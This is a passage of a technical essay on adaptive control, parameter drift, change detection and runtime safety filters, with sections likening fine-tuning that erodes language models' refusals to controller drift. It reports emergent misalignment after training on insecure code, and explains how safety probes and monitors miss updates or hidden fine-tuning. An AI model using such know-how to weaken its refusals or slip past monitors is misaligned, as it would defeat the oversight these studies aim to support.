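Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not "be used with confidence in practical designs". They published a journal version in 1985, with a commentary by Åström and an editor's note about the years of discussion the work had caused. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes their counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and places it among failures that theorists have since explained and learned to avoid.

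The oscillating command is the weaker part of the argument. The reference model hardly responds at 16.1 radians per second, so nobody has much reason to send such a command. A designer can also restrict the commands, as Rohrs and colleagues agree, but not the disturbances. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe the slow drift as a kind of instability that fixed-parameter feedback systems do not have.

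### Bursting

Some adaptive systems behave well for a long time, oscillate violently for a moment, and then settle again. Engineers call this bursting. It can happen only if the adaptation law can decrease the gains as well as increase them, as a self-tuning regulator's can.

Suppose the plant is *y*(next) = 2*y* + *u*. The regulator estimates the two coefficients, 2 and 1, and sets its feedback gain to the first estimate divided by the second. With the gain at 2, the output goes straight to zero. But while *u* is always −2*y*, any pair of estimates with the same ratio, such as 0.02 and 0.01, fits the data equally well. Noise can therefore move the estimates a long way without any visible effect. Near the true pair, an error of 0.01 in the first estimate changes the gain by 0.01. At 0.02 and 0.01, the same error changes the gain from 2 to 3, which puts this plant on the edge of instability.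 The output starts to swing. The swings and the changing gain supply the varied data that was missing, so the estimates return to 2 and 1 and another quiet period begins.

The underlying problem is a lack of persistent excitation. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) finds such bursts in several widely used estimation algorithms. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) derives a lower bound on the worst-case performance of a wide class of these algorithms when excitation is insufficient and perturbations are present. Replacing one algorithm in that class with another therefore can't remove the problem. A long record of good behaviour is also poor evidence of safety, because the estimates drift during quiet periods.

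### Five repairs and their prices

The simplest remedy is to keep the plant excited, so that the data keep the parameters from drifting. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) finds that excitation strongly affects whether disturbances and unmodelled dynamics cause trouble. But exciting the plant means disturbing it on purpose, so engineers more often change the adaptation law instead. The table shows the results of five standard changes for the reactor with the constant heat source, with temperature and gain both starting at zero. The gains and errors come from the equations without the lags, and the limit of 28.9 comes from the loop with the lags.

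| Change to *k*′ = *x*² | Long-run gain | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passes 28.9 | Unstable |
| Dead zone of 0.5 | 6.8 | 0.26 |
| Sigma-modification, *σ* = 0.01 | 6.8 | 0.26 |
| E-modification, *ν* = 0.01 | 11.6 | 0.12 |
| Projection, upper limit 20 | 20 | 0.06 |
| Normalisation alone | Passes 28.9 | Unstable |

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small. With a threshold of one half, the gain changes only when the energy-like quantity is falling, so the proof holds again, but only for an error of at most one half instead of zero. The designer has to know roughly how large the disturbance can be, because a threshold set too low lets the gain grow too far. A threshold of 0.03 would let it reach 36 before adaptation stopped, well past the stability limit.

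Sigma-modification, which Ioannou and Kokotovic introduced in the early 1980s, adds a leak to the adaptation law, which becomes *k*′ = *x*² − *σk*. The leak pulls the gain towards zero and stops the drift without any knowledge of the disturbance's size. It also acts when there is no disturbance. If someone removes the heat source, the gain slowly sinks below 3, the reactor becomes unstable, the temperature departs from normal and the gain climbs again. These bursts become smaller, and the reactor eventually settles with a permanent error of 0.17, whereas the original law would bring the error to zero without bursting.

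E-modification, due to Narendra and Annaswamy, makes the leak proportional to the size of the error: *k*′ = *x*² − *ν*|*x*|*k*. When the error is small, the leak almost stops, so the controller keeps more of what it has learned. In general, the method still guarantees only that the error stays bounded. Even without the heat source, this reactor has a resting point at a gain of 3 and an error of 0.03.

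Projection stops the gain at the edge of a permitted range. It leaves the law unchanged inside the range, so the error can still vanish when there is no disturbance. But the designer must know a range that contains a suitable gain and excludes the dangerous ones. An upper limit of 20 works here, while a limit of 40 would offer no protection. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of the lags, which the model left out. If the reactor later changes so much that it needs a gain of 25, the limit will prevent the controller from adapting.

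Normalisation divides the update by a measure of signal size, for example *k*′ = *x*²/(1 + *x*²). This stops large signals from causing violent changes in the gain and lets theorists handle unmodelled dynamics whose effects grow with the signals. It doesn't prevent slow drift, because the divisor is close to 1 when *x* is small. Designers therefore combine it with one of the other changes. Normalisation also slows the response to large errors. In the undisturbed reactor, the original law let a one-degree error grow to 3.16 degrees. Under the normalised law, the gain can't rise faster than 1 per unit of time, and the error grows at least ninetyfold before the gain reaches 3.

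Researchers have kept adding to this list. Nguyen, at NASA, adds a term whose effect engineers can analyze with standard linear-systems tools, and tests it on the Rohrs counterexample. He also finds a limit on the term's size that depends on the kind of uncertainty.

NASA's Space Launch System rocket uses adaptive control cautiously. Its engineers started with a fixed-gain controller and let adaptation adjust only the overall gain, so the rocket, unlike the drifting reactor, would still have a complete controller without the adaptive part. According to NASA, the adaptive part raises the gain when the tracking error is excessive and lowers it when undesirable frequencies appear in the control signal. A leak returns the gain to its designed value. In 2013 the engineers tested the software on an F/A-18 aircraft over more than 100 rocket-like trajectories, alongside a new study of the X-15 accident.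 *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, by VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, describes the system's development up to its flight on Artemis I.

### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

All these repairs limit how far or how fast the parameters move. L1 adaptive control, which Cao and Hovakimyan introduced in 2006, instead lets the estimates move very quickly and uses a low-pass filter to remove rapid changes from the control signal before it reaches the actuators. L1 refers to a measure of how much a filter can amplify the peak of a signal, which the designer uses to check that the loop is stable. Supporters argue that the filter separates the speed of learning from robustness. They also derive limits in advance on the system's transient behavior, which the classical reactor proof could not provide.

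Critics dispute whether the filter in L1 adaptive control helps and whether the method should be called adaptive. Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, argued that the filter makes performance and robustness worse than in standard adaptive designs, and that the very high adaptation speeds can cause numerical problems. Ortega and Panteley (2016), in *Adaptation Is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argued that the basic version produces the same control signal as a fixed linear controller. If so, an engineer could build that controller directly and leave out the estimates. Supporters see closeness to a fixed controller as an advantage because engineers can calculate how much delay and gain error such a controller tolerates.

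L1 controllers have performed well in flight. Engineers added unmodelled dynamics based on the Rohrs counterexample to a small unmanned aircraft, and the L1 controller kept it stable and predictable. NASA flew the method on a scale model of an airliner with simulated failures, and test pilots later flew it in a modified Learjet. These flights are strong evidence that L1 controllers can work on real aircraft with real lags. They don't rule out Ortega and Panteley's view, which implies that the equivalent fixed controller would fly just as well. Flying both controllers through the same failures would be a more direct test.

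### Networks that keep training

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can weaken the refusals even when nobody intends it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed this with ordinary instruction-following examples. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan et al., 2025) found that the choice of examples matters a great deal. Training on just 100 unusual examples selected from harmless datasets severely damaged the safety behaviour of several models. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) found that safety could also decline in agents that improve themselves through their own experience, including when they trained on data they had generated.

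This problem resembles missing excitation. If the new training data contain no dangerous requests, the loss does not change when the model stops refusing them. If *S* is a measure of the model's refusals, a small training step changes *S* by approximately −*η*∇*S*·∇loss, and nothing in the training procedure controls the sign of that product. The developer may therefore see the loss fall steadily while the refusals weaken, much as the reactor's operator sees the temperature improve while the gain drifts.

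This is only an analogy. In the reactor a disturbance causes the drift, whereas in fine-tuning the task itself moves the weights, and those weights may also affect refusals. The outcome can also differ, because a burst produces varied data that can correct a self-tuning regulator. If a model has stopped refusing, it produces no error on a dataset without dangerous requests, so training does not correct it.

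Harmful generalisation can come from the content of the training data, not only from missing data. In *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code did not show this effect. Both datasets consisted of code and left out those questions, so the difference came from what was in the examples, which persistent excitation doesn't capture.

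The repairs have counterparts too. Mixing safety examples into the new data resembles adding excitation. Penalising the squared distance from the original weights adds the term −*σ*(*w* − *w*₀) to each update, which has the same form as sigma-modification but with a leak towards the released model instead of towards zero. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that much of the safety training had its effect on the first few words of a model's answers. Limiting how much fine-tuning could change those words made the refusals more durable. For the reactor, an engineer can calculate that any gain between 3 and 28.9 is stable, but nobody has a comparable calculation for how far a language model's weights can move before it stops refusing. Developers therefore have to choose *σ* by experiment and test the result.

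## Detection: noticing that a system has changed

An operator who watched only the reactor's temperature had no warning that the reactor's gain was drifting. Whether a monitor detects such a change depends on what it measures and what it compares the measurements with.

### What the measurements can reveal

A system is observable if its measured outputs over some period, together with its inputs, determine its full state. Take a plant with two state variables and a sensor that measures only the first:

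*x*₁′ = −*x*₁ + *cx*₂, with *x*₂′ = 0.5*x*₂.

If *c* is not zero, an engineer can work out *x*₂ from *x*₁ and its rate of change. If *c* is zero, *x*₂ never affects the sensor, so *x*₂ can grow without limit while the readings stay normal. No monitor attached to that sensor can detect the growth, however good its statistics.

A linear system *x*′ = *Ax* with *n* state variables and measurements *y* = *Cx* is observable exactly when the matrices *C*, *CA* and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹, stacked on top of one another, have rank *n*. Here the rows are (1, 0) and (−1, *c*), so the rank is 2 unless *c* is zero. Detectability is a weaker property that requires only that every unobservable part of the state decays to zero by itself, as *x*₂ would if its coefficient were −0.5.

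In a nonlinear system such as a language model, whether a change shows in the outputs also depends on the inputs. If fine-tuning has weakened only a model's refusals, the change won't appear in the monitored answers until somebody sends a dangerous request. The developer therefore has to send test prompts or inspect the weights and internal signals.

### Observers and residuals

Engineers often need to track quantities that no sensor measures, so they use an observer, a simulated copy of the plant that receives the same inputs and uses the measured outputs to correct its estimates. The residual is the difference between the measurement and the observer's prediction. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes the ideal residual as zero without a fault and nonzero with one.

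For the reactor, with its coefficient of 3, an observer might be

*x̂*′ = 3*x̂* + *u* + 4(*x* − *x̂*).

If an unwanted heat source adds *f* to the plant, subtracting this equation from the plant's gives *r*′ = −*r* + *f* for the residual *r* = *x* − *x̂*. Without a fault, the residual decays to zero. With the earlier heat source, *f* = 1, it settles at 1 within about five units of time. It would have stayed there throughout the drift, even as adaptation cut the temperature error to 0.04. The controller can't mask the fault in the residual, because the observer's equation includes *u* and so accounts for everything the controller does.

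However, the designer has to know the coefficient, which adaptive control was meant to make unnecessary. An observer built with 2.5 instead of 3 gives *r*′ = −1.5*r* + 0.5*x* + *f*. Holding the reactor one degree above normal then produces a residual of 0.33 even without a fault. Engineers therefore have to tolerate small residuals, so they miss small faults. *Design of Linear Residual Generators* adds that large faults can push a plant well outside its usual range, which is why fault diagnosis often relies on physical models rather than models fitted to past data.

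Several residuals together can show which part has failed. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) includes an experiment with three residuals, each sensitive to only one of three faults. For unmanned aircraft, *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) treats an actuator fault as an extra state variable that the observer estimates. Changes in the fault from one step to the next act as an outside input to the estimation error, so without other disturbances the observer can estimate a constant fault exactly, but its estimate of a changing fault is always somewhat wrong.

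### How fast an alarm can be

Real residuals are noisy, so a monitor has to decide whether a run of slightly high readings is a change or just chance. The standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Let *f*₀ be the distribution of the readings before the change and *f*₁ the distribution afterwards. For each reading *x*, the monitor computes ℓ(*x*) = ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)), which is positive if the reading fits the changed distribution better. It keeps a running total with a floor at zero,

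*W* ← max(0, *W* + ℓ(*x*)),

and raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*.

Suppose the readings are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean moves from 0 to *δ*. Then ℓ(*x*) = *δx* − *δ*²/2. Before the change, this averages −*δ*²/2, so *W* keeps falling back to zero. After the change, it averages +*δ*²/2, so *W* climbs by that amount per reading on average. This rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much information each reading carries about the change.

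A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. In Xie, Zou and colleagues' *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), one simulated run has a shift of 0.1 standard deviations after 500 samples. A threshold of 2 raises the alarm 60 samples after the shift, while a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at sample 112. Setting *b* to the logarithm of the desired average time between false alarms gives the usual approximation:

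expected delay ≈ ln(samples between false alarms) / (information per sample).

| Shift, in standard deviations | Information per sample | Delay, one false alarm per 10,000 samples | Delay, one per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 147 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 | 3,680 |

Making false alarms ten thousand times rarer only doubles the delay, while a shift one tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to detect. The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms. For the smallest shift, a threshold of ln 10,000 is much higher than necessary, since it would produce a false alarm only about once in two million samples. Tuning the threshold to give exactly one false alarm per 10,000 samples would reduce the delays to roughly 15 samples for the largest shift and 600 for the smallest.

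Better statistics can't improve much on CUSUM. Lorden proved in 1971 that it is optimal in the limit of rare false alarms, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes as the first optimality result for worst-case change detection. Moustakides showed in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, which assumes the worst possible history before the change. Both results assume that the designer knows the distributions before and after the change. When normal behaviour could follow any of several distributions, *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) measures the information against the normal distribution closest to the changed one. If the normal mean might be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, a shift to 1 provides 0.125 units of information per sample instead of 0.5, and the delay rises from 18 samples to 74.

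These delays matter for a model that changes often. Suppose a developer releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor does, and has people grade 100 of the model's answers a day. A drop of one standard deviation in the grades takes about 18 answers to detect, so the developer can just detect it before the next release. A drop of a tenth of a standard deviation takes 18 days by the formula, and by then the developer has released 88 more versions.

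### How adaptation hides a change

Suppose an open window doubles the heat loss of the house with the adaptive thermostat, from 100 to 200 watts per degree. A monitor that checks only the temperature won't detect the change the next day, because the controller has already adapted. But the heater now uses 4 kilowatts instead of 2, and *L̂* has doubled.

Any feedback weakens a fault's effect on the output, and adaptation can remove that effect. Some engineers want this. *Fault tolerant controller design for a class of affine nonlinear systems* (2020) puts an adaptive block between the controller and the plant to hide faults from the controller, so the design needs no separate detection unit. The plant keeps working, but nobody learns that a part has failed until the remaining parts can no longer compensate.

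The remedy is to monitor the controller's actions and parameters as well as the output. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) does this for industrial equipment by estimating how the effect of each actuator has changed. It holds fixed the part of the model that predicts from past behaviour. Retraining that part too might let it account for some of the change, making the actuator look healthier than it is.

But on a mild day, *L̂* doesn't reveal the open window either. Active fault identification supplies the missing excitation by altering the plant's inputs so that even small faults show up quickly. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) notes that these extra inputs can worsen tracking or risk violating safety limits.

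A monitor can miss a change if it keeps updating its baseline. Suppose a reading drifts upwards by 0.001 standard deviations per sample, and the monitor compares it with a moving average that closes 1% of the gap at each step. The moving average then settles at a constant 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 standard deviations behind the reading. A CUSUM tuned to shifts of half a standard deviation accumulates evidence only when the mean gap exceeds a quarter of a standard deviation, so it would raise an alarm only by chance. Against a fixed baseline, the same drift amounts to one standard deviation after 1,000 samples and ten after 10,000.

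In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) added an adapter that kept correcting a frozen model's forecasts of the next 96 time steps. When the data changed permanently, the adapter adjusted to the change within 96 steps, while the frozen model's errors stayed high and could still have triggered an alarm. With feedback that would be available in practice, the corrected forecasts were worse than the frozen model's own in 29 of 30 comparisons.

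A frozen baseline keeps raising alarms after a change that everybody has accepted, such as a new season. An operator can run both, using the moving baseline to detect sudden changes and the frozen one to measure how much the system has changed in total.

### Monitors for learned models

The most direct monitor for a learned model tracks its risk, or average loss. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extended earlier tests of this kind to classifiers that update themselves on the unlabelled data they receive. The monitor averages the risk since release, scoring each version on the data it handled, and compares this with the original model's risk on its original data. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average risk since release exceeds an upper bound on the original risk by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound holds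 at all times simultaneously, so the designer can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If the true labels are available, the guarantee requires only bounded losses and independent data.

Without labels, the monitor uses the model's uncertainty in place of its loss. The false-alarm guarantee then requires the further assumption that the share of cases where the model is unsure but right does not exceed its original level by more than the share where it is confident but wrong. A model that becomes confidently wrong satisfies this assumption, but the monitor may miss the failure.

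Averaging errors over all steps since release also delays the alarm. If a model's error rate is 5% for its first 10,000 steps and then jumps to 25%, the running average takes another 3,333 steps to pass 10%, the alarm threshold for a tolerance of 5 percentage points. This delay occurs even with perfect measurement.

Conformal test martingales test for any change in the data, not only a rise in the average loss. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a betting game. The monitor scores how strange each new case is, for instance by its prediction error, and computes a *p*-value, the fraction of scores at least as high. If the cases are exchangeable (every ordering of them is equally likely), the *p*-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no bet on them is profitable on average. The monitor starts with one unit of wealth and might bet on small *p*-values by multiplying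 its wealth by 1.5 − *p* after each case. If strange cases push *p* down to about 0.1, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4 per case and passes 100 after 14 cases. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 100 without a change is at most 1%.

A plain martingale also raises alarms about harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. The model may do better if the patients become younger, but a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would make its predictions wrong. WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. When this one detects a shift, the main martingale gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones and tests whether the errors still look normal. If both martingales raise an alarm, the new inputs are probably too unlike the old ones for reweighting to help. If only the main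 one does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

On three datasets with harmful changes of this second kind, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm, while tests on the tracked risk took 537 to 803 with the same 1% limit on false alarms. However, WATCH needs the true outcome of each case, and its guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are right, so an alarm can also mean that the reweighting was poor. Early versions of the paper left out an assumption needed to guarantee that the *p*-values are independent. An alarm doesn't show how to respond, either. Lanotte (2026) points out in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* that a monitor alone can't tell a changed operating regime from a real loss of safety, so revising the monitor's own rules in response to an alarm is risky.

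Standard conformal martingales rank each new score among all scores so far, so the scores that follow a change gradually join the reference pool and make later ones look ordinary. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) keeps the pool fixed and divides the initial wealth among many bettors that start at different times, so that a long quiet period doesn't use it all up. In one test, the monitor received 8,000 clean images and then corrupted ones. Its median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier method with a fixed pool but no staggered starts.

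They also prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed level, the worst-case delay has to grow with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs, even when the designer knows both distributions. The delay grows because the monitor has to spread a fixed total probability of false alarm over unlimited time. CUSUM avoids this growth because its designer accepts that false alarms will keep occurring at some average interval.

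Exchangeability is easy to violate by accident. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, monitors based on conformal martingales raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs on uncorrupted data. Consecutive 96-step forecasts share 95 of the outcomes that determine their scores, so a single odd outcome affects 96 scores in a row, and the martingale counts each one as new evidence. In a simulation with no real change, this overlap raised the number of runs with false alarms from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the false-alarm guarantee when the scoring rule was fixed and correct. With a learning adapter, the same spacing reduced false alarms, but no theorem covers that case.

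### Hashes and comparisons between versions

Checking only whether a model's weights have changed requires no statistics. A cryptographic hash converts a file into a short string, and altering a single bit of the file changes the string, barring a coincidence too unlikely to matter. Comparing hashes therefore detects any edit immediately, with practically no false alarms.

A hash can reveal changes only in the bytes it is computed from. Hashing an agent's weights won't reveal new lessons it has written into its external memory. After an update using the method from *In-Cell Learning*, a hash of the rounded weights would still match the released file.

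A changed hash also doesn't show what the change does. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, changes the file throughout but is designed to leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Bitwise comparison of internal signals has the same weakness. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran identical weights on two types of graphics processor. The model's activations, the numbers its layers pass on, matched exactly at only one of the 17 layers compared, but the rate at which a safety monitor flagged harmless prompts changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

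Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find out what an update taught it. One method subtracts the old weights from the new, finds the directions in which each layer changed most, and flags prompts that activate those directions unusually strongly. Others compare the two versions' activations on the same text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) translates the differences into the words they make more likely, which can reveal the topic of the fine-tuning even when the text is unrelated to that topic. *Diff Mining* (2026) needs only the scores that both models give to possible next words, and ranks the words by how the fine-tuned model's predictions differ.

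Nobody can yet say which method works best, because the test results can't be compared. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that researchers tested the weight-based method on hidden triggers, counting how many prompts it caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. For an activation-based method, a language model graded written descriptions of what the fine-tuning had taught.

The tools can also show differences that aren't there. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a shared dictionary of features for two models and marks some features as belonging to only one of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test on a toy problem with known shared and exclusive factors. With 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 factors, the two groups of features differed in the same way as in real models. With 4,096 entries for 450 factors, the difference disappeared,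 so the difference can come partly from how the crosscoder was trained. Even a real difference may not come from the fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes checking this by retraining the dictionary in stages, changing the data and the model separately.

### Whether a probe survives an update

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, for instance to flag harmful requests. Developers train it on one version of the model, and a later update to the model can shift those activations.

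Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, froze them, and tested them after twelve kinds of update, for 2,520 combinations in all. Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop. Quantisation caused big drops in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusals least. The signal usually survived the update, since probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the loss. An alternative repair, learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones, needs no labels and was enough in all 111 cases that required repair.

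AUC measures only ranking, however, and a working probe also has a threshold. Suppose harmless prompts have Gaussian scores and the threshold flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the probe now flags 9% of harmless prompts. If every score falls by one standard deviation, the probe flags only 0.04% of harmless prompts but misses many more harmful ones.

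Shire and Kim found both effects in publicly released updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, in the worst case from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison, between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, that share fell so far that the share of harmful prompts detected dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUC changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison, and all 18 would have met Duan's criteria.

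They also compared ways of noticing the problem, using probes at many layers of the updated models. A rule based on AUC caught 2% of the damaging updates. A general test for any change in the distribution of scores caught most of them but raised an alarm for nearly half of the harmless ones. The best method checked the effect directly. It ran stored harmless prompts through the new model, estimated what fraction would now exceed the threshold, and raised an alarm if that fraction had doubled or halved. This method caught 92% of the damaging updates and correctly passed 90% of the others.

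Duan's repair restores the ranking but may leave the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim found that, with one common way of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate still missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tried. Resetting the threshold using the stored harmless prompts returned the rate to about 1%. But the developer can't use harmless prompts to measure how many harmful ones the probe still catches, so they also have to keep a labelled set of harmful prompts and run the probe on it after each update.

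## Safe limits: filters, fallbacks and pre-checked controllers

A monitor raises its alarm after something has changed, which may be too late for a reactor or an aircraft. Engineers therefore also limit what a learning controller can do to the plant. They put a simple mechanism between the learner and the plant to override dangerous actions, and prove that the plant stays within its limits whatever commands the learner sends. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex and need not be repeated when the controller changes. For a learner that produces a new version every few hours, this is a large advantage over testing each version. But the proof relies on a model of the plant, so a change in the plant can still invalidate it.

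### Which states are safe

A system can be within its limits now and still be bound to exceed them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no driver can prevent the crash. A useful safe set leaves out all such states. It must be invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

Whether a set is invariant depends on the controller and on how strong the actuators are. A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres of the wall from any speed up to 28 metres per second. If the brakes wear and deliver only half that deceleration, the limit falls to 20 metres per second. A car travelling at 25 metres per second at that distance would be in the safe set with good brakes, but is certain to crash with worn ones.

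To turn this into a rule for a controller, engineers describe the safe set by a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that, for well-behaved functions, the set is invariant exactly when *h* is not decreasing at any point on the edge. This condition applies only at the edge, where a correction may have to be abrupt. Forbidding *h* to decrease anywhere would be too strict, because the system could then never move closer to its limit. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a condition between these extremes:

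*h*′ ≥ −*α*(*h*),

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge but has to slow down as it does so. With *α*(*h*) = *h*, for example, *h* can shrink no faster than e⁻ᵗ, so it never reaches zero.

If some available action satisfies the condition in every state, *h* is a control barrier function. Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies the condition keeps the system in the set. A safety filter applies this result to a controller that has not been proved safe. Whenever the controller requests an action that violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the condition.

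### A filter for one variable

Consider the plant *x*′ = *u* + *d*, where *u* is the controller's action and *d* is a disturbance of at most 0.2 in either direction. The state *x* must not exceed 10. With *h* = 10 − *x* and *α*(*h*) = *h*, the barrier condition becomes *u* ≤ (10 − *x*) − *d*. The designer can't know *d* in advance and so uses its worst value:

*u* ≤ (10 − *x*) − 0.2.

At *x* = 9 the filter allows actions up to 0.8. If the learner outputs 0.5, the plant receives 0.5, and if the learner outputs 3, the plant receives 0.8. At *x* = 10 the largest allowed action is −0.2, which cancels the worst disturbance, so even a learner that always pushes upwards can't take *x* past 10.

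Suppose the plant has changed and *d* is now 0.5. If the learner keeps pushing *x* up, *x*′ = (10 − *x*) − 0.2 + 0.5, and the state settles at 10.3. The filter is working as designed, but its guarantee holds only while *d* stays within the bound it assumes. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set, here *x* ≤ 10.3. If the disturbance later returns to 0.2, the filter brings *x* back towards 10.

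Other broken assumptions can do more damage. In each row below, the learner pushes upwards as hard as the filter allows.

| Broken assumption | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | *x* approaches 10 |
| Bound on the disturbance is too low | 0.5 | *x* settles at 10.3 |
| Sensor reads 0.4 too low | 0.2 | *x* settles at 10.4 |
| Filter acts only once every 2 units of time | 0.2 | *x* swings between 9 and 11 |
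| Actuator can't go below −0.1 | 0.2 | *x* rises without limit |

The weak actuator is the worst case because no available action satisfies the condition near the limit, so *h* is not a control barrier function. Finding a valid *h* for a nonlinear plant with limited actuators is an open problem, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have also tried barrier filters on text from language models, where even the state is hard to define.

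### A fallback that can take over

The Simplex architecture replaces the learner instead of adjusting its actions. It consists of an advanced controller, a simple fallback controller and a rule for switching between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers safely and update control software while the system was running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the fallback doesn't have to match the advanced controller's abilities. A delivery robot's fallback might only steer it back to the path at low speed.

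Before each action, the switching rule predicts the resulting state and checks whether the fallback could keep the plant safe from there. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes over immediately from the current state, where it still works. Safety follows by induction, because the plant starts in a state from which the fallback works and every permitted action leads to another such state.

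Engineers can calculate these states in advance. Alternatively, the computer can simulate the fallback from the predicted state until the plant reaches a condition known to be safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at a safe height. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better for complex plants and changed models, but that long predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors. The X-15's pilot could also fall back by switching the adaptive controller off, but the aircraft had no automatic rule for doing so.

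F-16 fighters have carried a system of this type since 2014, with the human pilot as the unproved controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in one fixed manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up at 5 g, and starts the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

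The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had told them that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The engineers concluded from the results that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance. Waiting that long makes the system acceptable to pilots but leaves little room for errors in the model.

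The 2016 rescue is strong evidence that a simple fallback can protect an aircraft from an unverified controller. It is weaker evidence about learning controllers, because pilots rarely fly near the point of no return. A learner rewarded for speed may spend much of its time there and so depend on the switching rule far more often.

### When the model is slightly wrong

Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex design on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They computed in advance the positions and headings from which each of two fallback controllers could recover, which took about 100 minutes per controller. The slower fallback could recover from more states, while the faster one returned to the path sooner. To imitate a dangerous learner, they made the main controller steer the wrong way.

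In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the calculation, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres, even though the switching rule looked only one 0.05-second step ahead. With the same rule, the real robot strayed up to 11.4 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the rule switched too late.

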